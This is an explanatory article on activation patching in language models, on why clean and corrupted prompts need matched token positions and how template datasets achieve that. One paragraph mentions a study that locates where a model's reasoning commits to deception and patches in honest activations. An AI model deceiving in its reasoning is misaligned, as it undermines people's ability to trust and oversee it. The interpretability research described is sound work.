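# Matching token positions between clean and corrupted prompts in activation patching

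## Activation patching and token positions

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. The researcher then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding activations with the stored ones. If the output changes, the overwritten activations carried something the behaviour depends on. The technique, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Much of the work that uses it concerns language models, which compute a separate set of activations for each token (piece of text) in the input. Two inputs may not have the same tokens in the same positions, so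 researchers need to take care when deciding which activations correspond.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may be split into three or four. A token's position is its index in the prompt.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, continues it. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues also used a second version of their sentences, with three unrelated names in place of the originals. With Alice, Bob and Charlie as the new names,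 the pair looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to |
| Corrupted | When | Alice | and | Bob | went | to | the | store | , | Charlie | gave | a | drink | to |

The first row of words is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The second is the corrupted prompt, which many papers call the counterfactual. It is grammatical, but no name repeats, so nothing identifies one name as the answer.

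The model holds a vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but it lets later layers read what earlier layers added.

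Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, move information between positions. In simplified form, a head's output at position t is

output(t) = Σ A(t, j) · W · x(j), summed over positions j = 0 to t

where x(j) is the residual vector at position j and W is a matrix of learned weights. The numbers A(t, j), which the head computes afresh for each prompt, set how much position t takes from position j. When A(t, j) is large, researchers say that the head at t "attends to" j. The sum stops at t, so information only ever travels rightwards through the sentence.

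Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which reads the vector at each position and writes its result back to the same position, so only attention can move information about the "John" at position 3 to the "to" at position 13. That information must reach position 13 to affect the prediction, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at position 13 into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

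### Patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and cache its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with its cached clean value, and let the rest of the model compute as usual from there.

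The researcher compares the third run with the second, then repeats the third for each place of interest. A place can be as coarse as the whole residual vector at one layer and position, or as fine as one head's output or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with coarse patches. For the pair above, a coarse patch would copy the residual vector entering layer 5 at position 9 of the "John" sentence into the same layer and position of the "Charlie" sentence.

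The usual metric is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), at the last position. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this metric partly because the subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as components that make the model expect a name. The logit difference is also roughly linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

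To compare results across prompts, researchers rescale the logit difference (LD) into the share that a patch recovers:

recovered = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. A patch can raise the metric by lowering the wrong name's logit without raising the right name's, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two logits separately.

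### Denoising and noising

The three steps above describe denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary to keep the behaviour.

Denoising and noising can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B give it the right input. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour, so only noising reveals that A matters. If either A or B is enough for C, the results reverse. GPT-2 small has something close to this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the answer to the output,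 the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads copied it instead.

Noising is now the default for ranking components, according to Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, who worked out exactly how the two measurements differ. Write Y(prompt, value) for the output when the model runs on one prompt while one component takes its value from a possibly different prompt. Then:

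- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The gap between the two effects is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by both effects on the Mary-and-John task. The rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names, but at 0.509 when it introduced three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names dropped to 0.15.

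That is a reason, separate from token positions, to keep the two prompts nearly identical. But patching then finds only components that deal with the difference between the prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that handle who the person is, but not components that represent "the answer is a country", since that holds in both runs. They suggest narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks and wide ones, such as replacing all the names, for confirming that a proposed mechanism is complete.

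### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablating a component means replacing its output to see how the model behaves without its contribution. The choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, which is the same as noising, uses the component's output from a run on another prompt.

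Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced activations with zeros, possibly because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean activations over the three-name sentences, which erase what varies across those sentences (which name is where) and keep what stays the same. Token positions must line up for this to work, so they averaged only within sentences built on the same template. The argument for resampling is that every component then holds a value it would really take on some input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, bases its evaluations on resampling.

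Activation patching is usually used to find a circuit, the subgraph responsible for a given behaviour when the model is drawn as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes. An edge connects one component's output to another's input. Many edges stay within a single position, but attention edges can cross from one position to another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) distinguishes three such edges for a head at position t that reads from position j. One carries the query at t and another carries the key at j, and the head compares these two vectors to set A(t, j). The third carries the value at j, which is the content the head moves to t.

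The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads, and its main line is easy to follow on the numbered sentence:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at position 9. They attend back to position 3 and record that "John" has occurred before.
- S-Inhibition Heads act at position 13 and attend to 9. They pick up that record and steer the next group away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
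- Name Mover Heads, also at 13, attend to position 1 and copy "Mary" to the output.

In this account, each head is paired with a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), but only 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour once the researcher has ablated everything outside it. Wang and colleagues compared average logit differences: their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which leaves 87%. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio with the same form as the recovery formula:

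faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The two definitions give the same percentage only if the empty circuit scores zero, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. A good score also does not prove that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head version. Wang and colleagues still showed that it was incomplete, because knocking out further heads made it fail while the full model continued to perform the task.

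### Where the signal sits, layer by layer

A common first experiment patches the residual stream at each layer and position in turn and plots the recovered share as a grid. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library, does this for GPT-2 small. Its corruption is narrower than the three-name one because it changes only the second mention. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", it replaces the second "John" with "Mary". This changes the correct answer from Mary to John, and the average logit difference goes from 3.55 to −3.55. A patch that brought the difference to zero would score 0.5.

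Positions here are numbered as in the table above. The demo's numbers are one higher because the library puts a start marker first. In the early layers, nearly all the recovery comes from patching position 9, the second mention. At layers 7 and 8 it shifts to position 13 and stays there in later layers. Patching any other position has little effect.

Some of these results follow from the architecture alone. Positions 0 to 8 come before the only token that differs, and information only travels rightwards, so the two runs hold identical vectors there and patching changes nothing. At the input to the first layer, patching position 9 restores the original name, so recovery has to be complete. After the last layer, only position 13 affects the prediction. The experiment adds that the information moves from position 9 to position 13 at particular layers, and that the positions of "gave", "a" and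 "drink" play no important part in carrying it. The timing also agrees with the circuit, since all four S-Inhibition Heads, which carry information from position 9 to position 13, are in layers 7 and 8.

Changing the corruption changes the grid. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran the same kind of sweep on the same model and task, using 30 pairs that differed in which two names they used. Recovery at the indirect object's position was positive at every layer. At the subject's position, it was strongly negative in the early layers and faded towards the middle. The last position became the active site only by layers 10 and 11.

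Researchers interpret patching results from newer models in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) sweeps a Llama model doing sums with weekdays, months and hours. The number to be added reaches the last token at layer 15, and the result is in place around layer 18. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches a model that takes both images and text. Among the text tokens, only the token naming a shape and a later colon affect the answer when patched. The signal is at the shape token through the early layers and at the colon from layer 23.

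All such grids are built from one operation. The TransformerLens demo does it in a single line of code, which sets the corrupted run's vector at position p to the clean run's vector at position p. Layers can be matched by number because layer 8 is the same set of weights whatever the prompt, but a position number is only a count of the preceding tokens. Position 9 holds the giver in both sentences of the table because the sentences share a frame. If one of them had "grocery store" in it, its position 9 would be a comma. Researchers therefore can't rely on position number alone to decide which activation in one run corresponds to which in the other.

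## Why patching at a position needs matched prompts

Patching tools copy activations from index p to index p without checking which tokens are there. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), a test listing of the library's patching code, includes one function that copies at a single index and another that copies one head's output at every index at once. The researcher must make sure that index p has the same role in both prompts. A token's role is what it does in its sentence that matters for the task, such as naming the subject for the second time. Two prompts form a matched pair if they have the same number of tokens and the same role at every position.

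### One extra word

The three-name sentence stops matching its partner as soon as it gains a word. Here it is from position 6 onwards, with "old" inserted before "store":

| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to | |
| Corrupted | the | old | store | , | Charlie | gave | a | drink | to |

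Positions 0 to 6 still match, and patches there work as intended because no vector before position 7 depends on the new word. From position 7 on, the two tokens at each position have different roles.

Suppose a researcher uses noising at position 9 to see what happens when the second "John" becomes an unrelated name. The patch overwrites "John" with a comma's vector instead. At the input to the first layer, this is exactly the same as running the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, gave a drink to". Write c for the clean vectors and k for the corrupted ones. The change at position 9 is then

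k(9) − c(9) = [k(10) − c(9)] + [k(9) − k(10)]

The bracket k(10) − c(9) is the intended change, from "John" to "Charlie". The bracket k(9) − k(10) is a change of role, from a name to a comma. The experiment gives one number for both changes combined. That number may look right because "John" now occurs only once, so nothing identifies "Mary" as the answer, and the logit difference should fall about as much as it would have with "Charlie" in place.

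Patching at position 13 fails differently depending on the direction of the patch. In a matched pair, denoising the last position after the final layer fully recovers the clean logit difference. Here the same patch recovers nothing, because position 13 of the corrupted run is "drink" and the model predicts from position 14. Noising at position 13 replaces the vector for "to" with the one for "drink", so the model predicts what follows "drink". The logit difference still collapses, because the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, and the plot looks normal. The metric only compares the logits of the two names, so it doesn't show that the model has stopped predicting a name.

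### Alignment within a pair and across examples

Alignment within a pair, the condition discussed so far, means that position t has the same role in a clean prompt and its corrupted partner. Alignment across examples is a separate condition, which requires position t to have the same role in every prompt of the dataset.

Prompts in a dataset can match within each pair but not across pairs. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and kept the template when they changed the names, so the two prompts in each pair match, but the templates differ from one another. Suppose a dataset contains the familiar sentence and also "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". Position 9 is the second "John" in the familiar sentence and a full stop in the other.

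Which condition a researcher needs depends on the operation:

| Operation | Within a pair | Across examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one position | Same role at that position | Not needed |
| Patch a head's output at all positions | Same length, same role throughout | Not needed |
| Swap a head's whole attention pattern | Same length, same role throughout | Not needed |
| Position-wise mean ablation | No pair involved | Same role at each position |
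| Average a position's score over a dataset | Same role at that position | Same role at that position |

Patching all positions at once still requires matched prompts, because activations are copied index by index. But it gives a single score per pair, which a researcher can average even when some pairs are longer than others. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies. Three patched all token positions, three patched specific ones, and one did both at different stages. Patching all positions makes sense for heads and MLPs but not for the residual stream, because copying the whole stream at one layer just replaces the corrupted run's state with the clean run's. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the stream only at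 the last token before the model's choice.

Patching attention patterns requires a stricter match. A head's pattern is the square array of its weights A(t, j), with one row and one column per position. If one prompt has 14 tokens and the other has 15, the arrays have different sizes and copying the whole pattern fails. Copying a single row t can still work, but the positions it attends to must match as well as position t. Row 9 of a Duplicate Token Head puts its weight on column 3, where the first "John" is, so column 3 must have the same role in the other prompt.

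Mean ablation has no corrupted partner to match. Done position by position, it replaces a component's output at t with the average at t over a reference set:

μ(t) = (1/N) Σ a(i, t), summed over prompts i = 1 to N

If half the prompts have a name at position 9 and half have a full stop, the mean activation μ(9) blends the two into a value the model may never produce on real text. Patching in this mean erases the grammatical role along with the name. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging within each template, but that leaves few sentences per average, around seven by Miller and colleagues' count. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's measured faithfulness rises steadily with the size of the reference set, so the small sample affects the score.

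*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the averages by position number over 20,000 samples. The paper notes that some Mary-and-John prompts are longer than others, which leaves fewer samples for the later positions. Its own method learns replacement values instead of averaging, with a separate constant for each position within the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant for all positions at or beyond that length.

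The standard code for averaging patching scores over a dataset also assumes that token positions match across prompts. TransformerLens applies one index to every pair in a batch and stores one number for the batch. If the batch mixes templates, the score for position 9 could combine the effect of patching a name in one prompt with that of patching a full stop in another.

### Full, partial and no alignment

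Haklay and colleagues distinguish two degrees of alignment across examples. Under full alignment, all prompts come from one template. Their example is the Greater-Than task, in which the model should complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The prompts all have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same meaning in every prompt, so researchers can average scores position by position.

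Partial alignment means that only certain named roles match. In the Mary-and-John data there are five, each a single token:

- the indirect object, "Mary" at position 1
- the first mention of the subject, "John" at position 3
- the token after it, "went" at position 4
- the second mention of the subject, position 9
- the last token, position 13

In the "Then," sentence, the same five roles are at positions 2, 4, 5, 10 and 14. A researcher can look up the right index in each prompt and average by role. Wang and colleagues chose these roles by hand, and Haklay and colleagues note that the roles were enough to build a faithful circuit. However, this method requires the researcher to know in advance which roles matter.

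*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, also has to combine results from prompts with different templates and token lengths. It averages recovery scores by component and position. When a corruption changes both the word and the target letter, it keeps the word's positions separate from the letter's.

Without alignment, the prompts share no useful set of roles. For example, two prompts that contain the same question followed by free-form answers match through the end of the question and then diverge.

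### Why equal length is not enough

Equal length is easy to check, and it guarantees only that the arrays fit. These two prompts both have 14 tokens:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to |
| Corrupted | At | the | store | , | Alice | met | Bob | , | and | Charlie | gave | a | drink | to |

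Tokens at the same position have the same role in both prompts only from position 9 on. Denoising position 1 overwrites the corrupted prompt's vector for "the" with the clean prompt's vector for "Mary" and leaves "Alice" in place. Swapping in the clean attention pattern of a Duplicate Token Head makes position 9 attend to a comma. Neither patch raises an error, whereas swapping a whole attention pattern between prompts of unequal length would.

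Roles can also change while the sentence frame stays fixed. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" turns the earlier "Mary" from the indirect object into the subject. The right answer moves from "Mary" at position 1 to "John" at position 3, so the experiment can't separate the answer's identity from its location. Heimersheim and Nanda list another corruption that swaps all the names, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is again "John", but it is now at position 1, as in the clean prompt. Patching with this pair traces which name is the answer while holding its location constant.

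Two prompts can have matching token positions while the model processes the relevant information at different positions, which a tokeniser check can't detect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a post on a fast gradient-based estimate of patching, discusses "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum". After "The", each landmark's name takes four tokens: "E", "iff", "el", "Tower" and "Co", "los", "se", "um". Patching the residual stream has a large effect at both the third and the fourth of these tokens. Nanda guesses that the model recognises the Colosseum at "se" and the Eiffel Tower at "Tower", since the name is fairly obvious by then. If so, a patch at "Tower" brings in information about the Eiffel Tower, while a patch at "se" mostly damages information about the Colosseum.

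Some studies match only the length of the prompts because their material doesn't allow a closer match. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in which a model's reasoning commits to deception, and patches in activations from an honest continuation. If the honest text is too short, the researchers append more honest sentences until it has enough tokens. They then copy the activation at its j-th token into the j-th position of the deceptive sentence. Because the two texts have different words in different places, the result can tell us something about the sentence as a whole but little about any token in it.

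The same problem arises with reward models, which score answers for use in training. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) swaps a layer component's activations over the full sequence between a preferred and a rejected answer. Across about 695 answer pairs per model, the patching effects disagreed with a simpler calculation of each component's contribution to the score, with a mean rank correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate for the patch. The disagreement may also arise because tokens at the same index in the two answers generally play different roles.

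### What position encoding adds

Suppose the researcher notices the extra "old" and copies the activation at "John" (index 9) onto "Charlie" (index 10). The two names play the same role, but the activation is now one position later. How much that matters depends on how the model represents position.

GPT-2 uses absolute position embeddings. The first layer's input at index t is E(token) + p(t), where p(t) is a learned vector for that index. The "John" vector copied from index 9 to index 10 therefore still contains p(9). The run now has p(9) at both the comma and "John", and p(10) nowhere. This disturbs heads that attend by position, such as the Previous Token Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which carry information from one token to the next. At "gave", index 11, such a head would normally attend to the vector containing p(10).

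Vectors from later layers can also carry the position of an earlier token. Wang and colleagues report that Duplicate Token Heads write the position of the earlier mention into the residual stream, so the vector for the second "John" then contains something like a pointer to position 3. If the extra word came at the start, as in "When old Alice and Bob", position 3 would be "and", and a pointer patched into that prompt would refer to the wrong token.

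Most newer open models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. As Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, set out, each head instead rotates its query q at position m and its key k at position n by angles that depend on the index. Writing R(m) for the rotation at m, the attention score is

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k

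so only the distance n − m enters. A residual vector that moves from index 9 to index 10 gets the rotation for index 10 like any other vector there, and a head at "gave" that attends one place back will find it. Copying a key after its rotation is a different matter. That key keeps the angle for index 9, so the head at index 11 scores it as if it were two places back.

Rotary models still hold some absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much better they could predict attention scores by adding absolute positions to a model that already had a free parameter for every distance. The gain in explained variance peaked at 0.05 for a single head in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. They trace it to two sources:

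- **The causal mask.** Attention sums stop at the current position, so the number of terms in the normalisation grows with the index. A shifted vector meets the normalisation of its new place.
- **The residual stream.** The vectors themselves come to vary with position, and a shifted vector takes this part with it.

The effect is strongest in the first five positions and small after the first 25. Typical patching sentences fit within those 25 positions. But Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores, not patching results, and the average gain in Llama was only 0.012. A shift of one place probably disrupts patching much less in a rotary model than in GPT-2.

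The first token needs more care because many heads put most of their attention on it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on that token alone. Llama and Mistral put the same start marker at the front of every prompt, but Qwen doesn't, so the first word of the text takes that position. In two of Qwen's layer-5 heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output at position 64. Adding a word to the start of a Qwen prompt could therefore change activations far from that word.

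A matched pair avoids all this, because each vector goes back to the index it came from. But the patch also leaves positional information unchanged, so it cannot show which components use that information. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. The model computes the share of preceding characters that are "x". One of its edges carries only positional information, which the program needs. Patching that edge from another input has no effect, so this test leaves the edge out of the circuit, but replacing its value with zeros breaks the computation, so that test includes it.

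### How guides and papers state the requirement

Sources differ on whether equal token counts are helpful or required. According to a comment in the TransformerLens code, it "helps a lot" if the corrupted prompt has the same number of tokens. Nanda calls aligned positions "really convenient" but complains that building such prompts by hand is laborious. Zhang and Nanda include equal sequence length in their definition of token replacement, the corruption method they recommend.

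*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, calls position-aligned patching "impossible" once the token count changes. It damages prompts in four ways but patches only two of them, replaced words and misspellings, because dropped words and added distractors change the length. Even for those two, it discards pairs whose token counts differ. "Impossible" is accurate for copying a whole sequence or swapping attention patterns, but too strong for patching one position whose role the researcher has checked.

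One workaround for prompts of different lengths is to patch index by index and stop at the end of the shorter prompt, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) does in 215 cases across four model sizes. Applied to the "old" sentence, this would put seven vectors in the right position and seven one position off, and leave the final "to" unpatched. The code would run, but the results would have the same faults as the single-position patches above. The temporal-preference study, whose prompts also differ in length, instead maps positions between the section markers of its template.

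Adding random noise to a prompt's own embeddings removes the need for a matched second prompt, because the corrupted run has the same tokens in the same order. Alignment across examples still depends on the dataset. The drawback is that noised embeddings are unlike anything the model was trained on. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did. On the Mary-and-John task with noise, a Duplicate Token Head in the first layer appeared harmful on two of their three metrics, although it helps on clean prompts. They suspect that noise disrupts this head because the head reads the noised embeddings directly. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that with slightly less noise, the model can still give the correct answer despite the corruption.

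## How matched prompts are built and what they exclude

Researchers who patch position by position usually keep token positions matched by building their prompts from a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots filled from word lists. In the Mary-and-John sentence, nine of the 14 tokens belong to the frame, and the other five are the three names, the place and the object. Both prompts share the frame, so only the slot fillers can misalign the tokens.

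### Keeping the slots the same length

Replacing a one-token name with a two-token name would shift every later token one place to the right. The simplest way to prevent this is to use only words that the tokeniser encodes as single tokens. The Mary-and-John sentences contain only single-token names, as Zhang and Nanda note, so swapping names never changes a sentence's length in tokens. Single-token words also help align different examples, because each slot takes up one position whichever word fills it.

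Few landmark names fit into one token, so for factual prompts researchers use a looser rule: the two subjects in a pair must have the same number of tokens. "The Colosseum" can replace "The Eiffel Tower" because they have the same number of tokens in GPT-2. Subject length can still vary between pairs, so one pair may have two-token subjects and another six-token subjects. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 factual pairs this way, taking all the prompts from an existing collection of facts. To compare positions, they grouped them by role, such as the last token of the subject or its middle tokens.

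Researchers generate candidate prompts, run the tokeniser and drop any pairs whose token counts still differ. Many also drop prompts that the model gets wrong, since a clean run without the behaviour gives them nothing to explain. Haklay and colleagues kept only the Mary-and-John sentences that each model completed correctly. On sentences that name Mary first, GPT-2 small was 92.5% accurate and Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, was 71.7% accurate. The filter therefore removed more of the data for Llama-3-8B, on a task that other researchers had designed around GPT-2 small.

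### Indirect object identification

Much of the later work follows the pattern of Wang and colleagues' 2022 dataset. In 2024, Miller and colleagues described the circuit found with it as the most studied in any language model. The dataset has 15 templates, and each can take its names in two orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, where the last A is the word the model should predict. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has the order BABA.

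The two sentences have the same words, the same length and the same answer. However, three of the five roles that Wang and colleagues tracked are in different places:

| Role | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1 (Mary) | 3 (Mary) |
| Subject, first mention | 3 (John) | 1 (John) |
| Token after the first mention | 4 (went) | 2 (and) |
| Subject, second mention | 9 (John) | 9 (John) |
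| Last token | 13 (to) | 13 (to) |

Wang and colleagues could still combine the two orders because they looked up each role's position in each sentence. The lookup is this simple only for single tokens, which is one reason the names had to be short. A role can also cover different parts of speech. For example, the token after the first mention is a verb in one order and a conjunction in the other.

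Haklay and colleagues wanted scores for the whole sentence, which they divided into labelled spans that had to come in a fixed order. ABBA and BABA prompts put the first two names in opposite orders, so they separated the prompts into two datasets and used ABBA for their main results. A single label covering both early names would have allowed them to keep one dataset, but it would also have mixed the signals from Mary and John.

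Name order also affects measured results. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness was consistently higher on BABA sentences than on ABBA ones. An average over both orders therefore depends on how many of each the dataset contains, even though every sentence passes the same checks on length and vocabulary.

### Greater-Than

Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien introduced the Greater-Than task in 2023 to study how GPT-2 small compares numbers. Its only template is "The {event} lasted from the year {year} to the year {century}". A typical prompt gives 1741 as the first year of a war and stops after "17", and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41.

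To corrupt a prompt, researchers change the last two digits of the starting year to "01", so 1741 becomes 1701. A war that began in 1701 could have ended in almost any later year of the century, so the prompt no longer rules out the numbers between 01 and 41. Haklay and colleagues measure the effect as the probability of valid end years minus the probability of invalid ones.

GPT-2 splits the year into "17" and "41", so the corruption changes exactly one token. Because the event is also a single token, every prompt is 12 tokens long. Counting from 0, position 7 always holds the last two digits of the starting year and position 11 the unfinished end year. This full alignment makes Greater-Than more convenient than the Mary-and-John data, but its prompts cover far less language because they differ only in an event and some digits.

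### The same prompts under another tokeniser

GPT-2 small gets 100% of the Greater-Than prompts right in Haklay and colleagues' test, and Llama-3-8B gets 0%. The larger model fails because its tokeniser divides four-digit years in a different place:

| Model | Year in the clean prompt | Year in the corrupted prompt | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 17, 41 | 17, 01 | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 174, 1 | 170, 1 | 17 |

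Llama's tokenizer normally splits a year into three digits followed by one. The prompt stops after two digits, and a two-digit token followed by another two-digit number presumably never appeared in the model's training data. The model produces whitespace and gives the right answer a low probability. The score of 0% therefore doesn't show whether Llama can compare two years.

A length filter would not catch this problem, because every year takes two tokens under Llama's tokeniser and the prompts still have equal lengths. No single position holds the last two digits of the starting year, since "174" combines the century with the first of them. The corruption also no longer changes the same tokens in every prompt. Changing 1741 to 1701 alters only the first token of the year, while changing 1745 to 1701 alters both. To adapt the template, a researcher would have to end it before the final year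 or after its third digit, and either choice changes what the model has to predict. Haklay and colleagues left Llama out of this task.

For Llama, the researchers built another dataset from WinoBias, a benchmark for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a doctor offers a nurse apples "because she had too many of them", and the prompt then asks which of the two "she" refers to. The right answer is the doctor. When the right answer went against the stereotype, as it does here, Llama chose the profession that fit the stereotype 64.8% of the time. The researchers were studying these errors, so for this dataset they kept the prompts that Llama got wrong.

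The WinoBias data uses 33 pairs of templates and 32 single-token professions, so a flight attendant can appear only as an "attendant". The two templates in a pair begin alike but end differently, which changes the right answer from the first profession to the second. For example, "had too many of them" becomes "might like them". Haklay and colleagues split the prompts by ending, by pronoun and by whether they fit the stereotype, which produced eight datasets. Within each dataset, every profession is one token, but the text around the professions still varies in length.

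Choosing a corrupted prompt was also difficult, because a researcher could change the pronoun, the professions or both, and each choice would isolate a different part of the process. Haklay and colleagues avoided the choice by ablating with activations averaged over 16 examples that covered all the types.

Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by choosing how text is tokenised. For one set of experiments in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, the researchers trained small transformers on number sequences and gave every integer from 0 to 13,000 its own token, so they could replace 10240 with 0 without shifting any other token. Pretrained models come with fixed tokenisers, and a word list that works for one model needs to be checked again for the next.

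### What length filters leave

Two studies from 2026 show the cost of filtering on material that is less regular than names and years. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether language models know individual drugs or just recognise the endings of their names. Many drug names end in a standard affix that marks a class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. The researchers took each real name apart and replaced its stem, its affix or both with invented text:

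| Stem | Affix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | ampicillin |
| Invented | Real | dimicillin |
| Real | Invented | ampiglimto |
| Invented | Invented | dimiglimto |

Patching activations from "dimicillin" into "dimiglimto" shows where the model uses the ending. This test excludes single-token names because they have no separate ending to patch.

The researchers began with 653 drugs and made ten sets of variants for each, 6,530 in total. They matched the invented parts to the real ones by number of letters, but strings of the same length can have different numbers of tokens. For patching, they kept a set only if its four names had the same token count and its four full prompts did as well. They also required the model's responses to the real name and the fully invented one to differ by more than 0.1 in probability. This left 168 sets (under 3%), covering 56 affixes (about 9%).

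Mo and colleagues report only the combined result of both filters, so it is uncertain how much of this loss comes from length alone, but their other figures give a rough idea. In the multiple-choice version of the task, 269 of the 653 drugs had a reliably large response in OLMo, the main model they studied. Each of these drugs should therefore have had at least one set that passed the second filter. Since only 56 affixes survived, the token-length rule probably removed most of the otherwise usable drugs.

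The surviving names may also be unrepresentative. A tokeniser tends to keep frequent strings together, so a famous drug may take fewer tokens than an invented name with the same number of letters, and its sets would then fail the filter. Across three models and two tasks, Mo and colleagues found no significant correlation between how a name splits into tokens and how much the model relies on its affix. This makes it somewhat less likely that the filter selected drugs with unusual affix effects, but they did not directly compare the surviving drugs with the discarded ones.

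For the drug names that remained, patching to restore the affix had its strongest effects at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. A second model, Qwen, showed the same pattern. These patching results cover only a small part of the 653 drugs included in the study's behavioural results.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* starts with up to 500 ordinary benchmark questions for each of three tasks, none longer than 250 tokens. Its patching experiments cover only replaced or misspelled words. They exclude deletion, which, along with replacement, reduced the models' accuracy the most.

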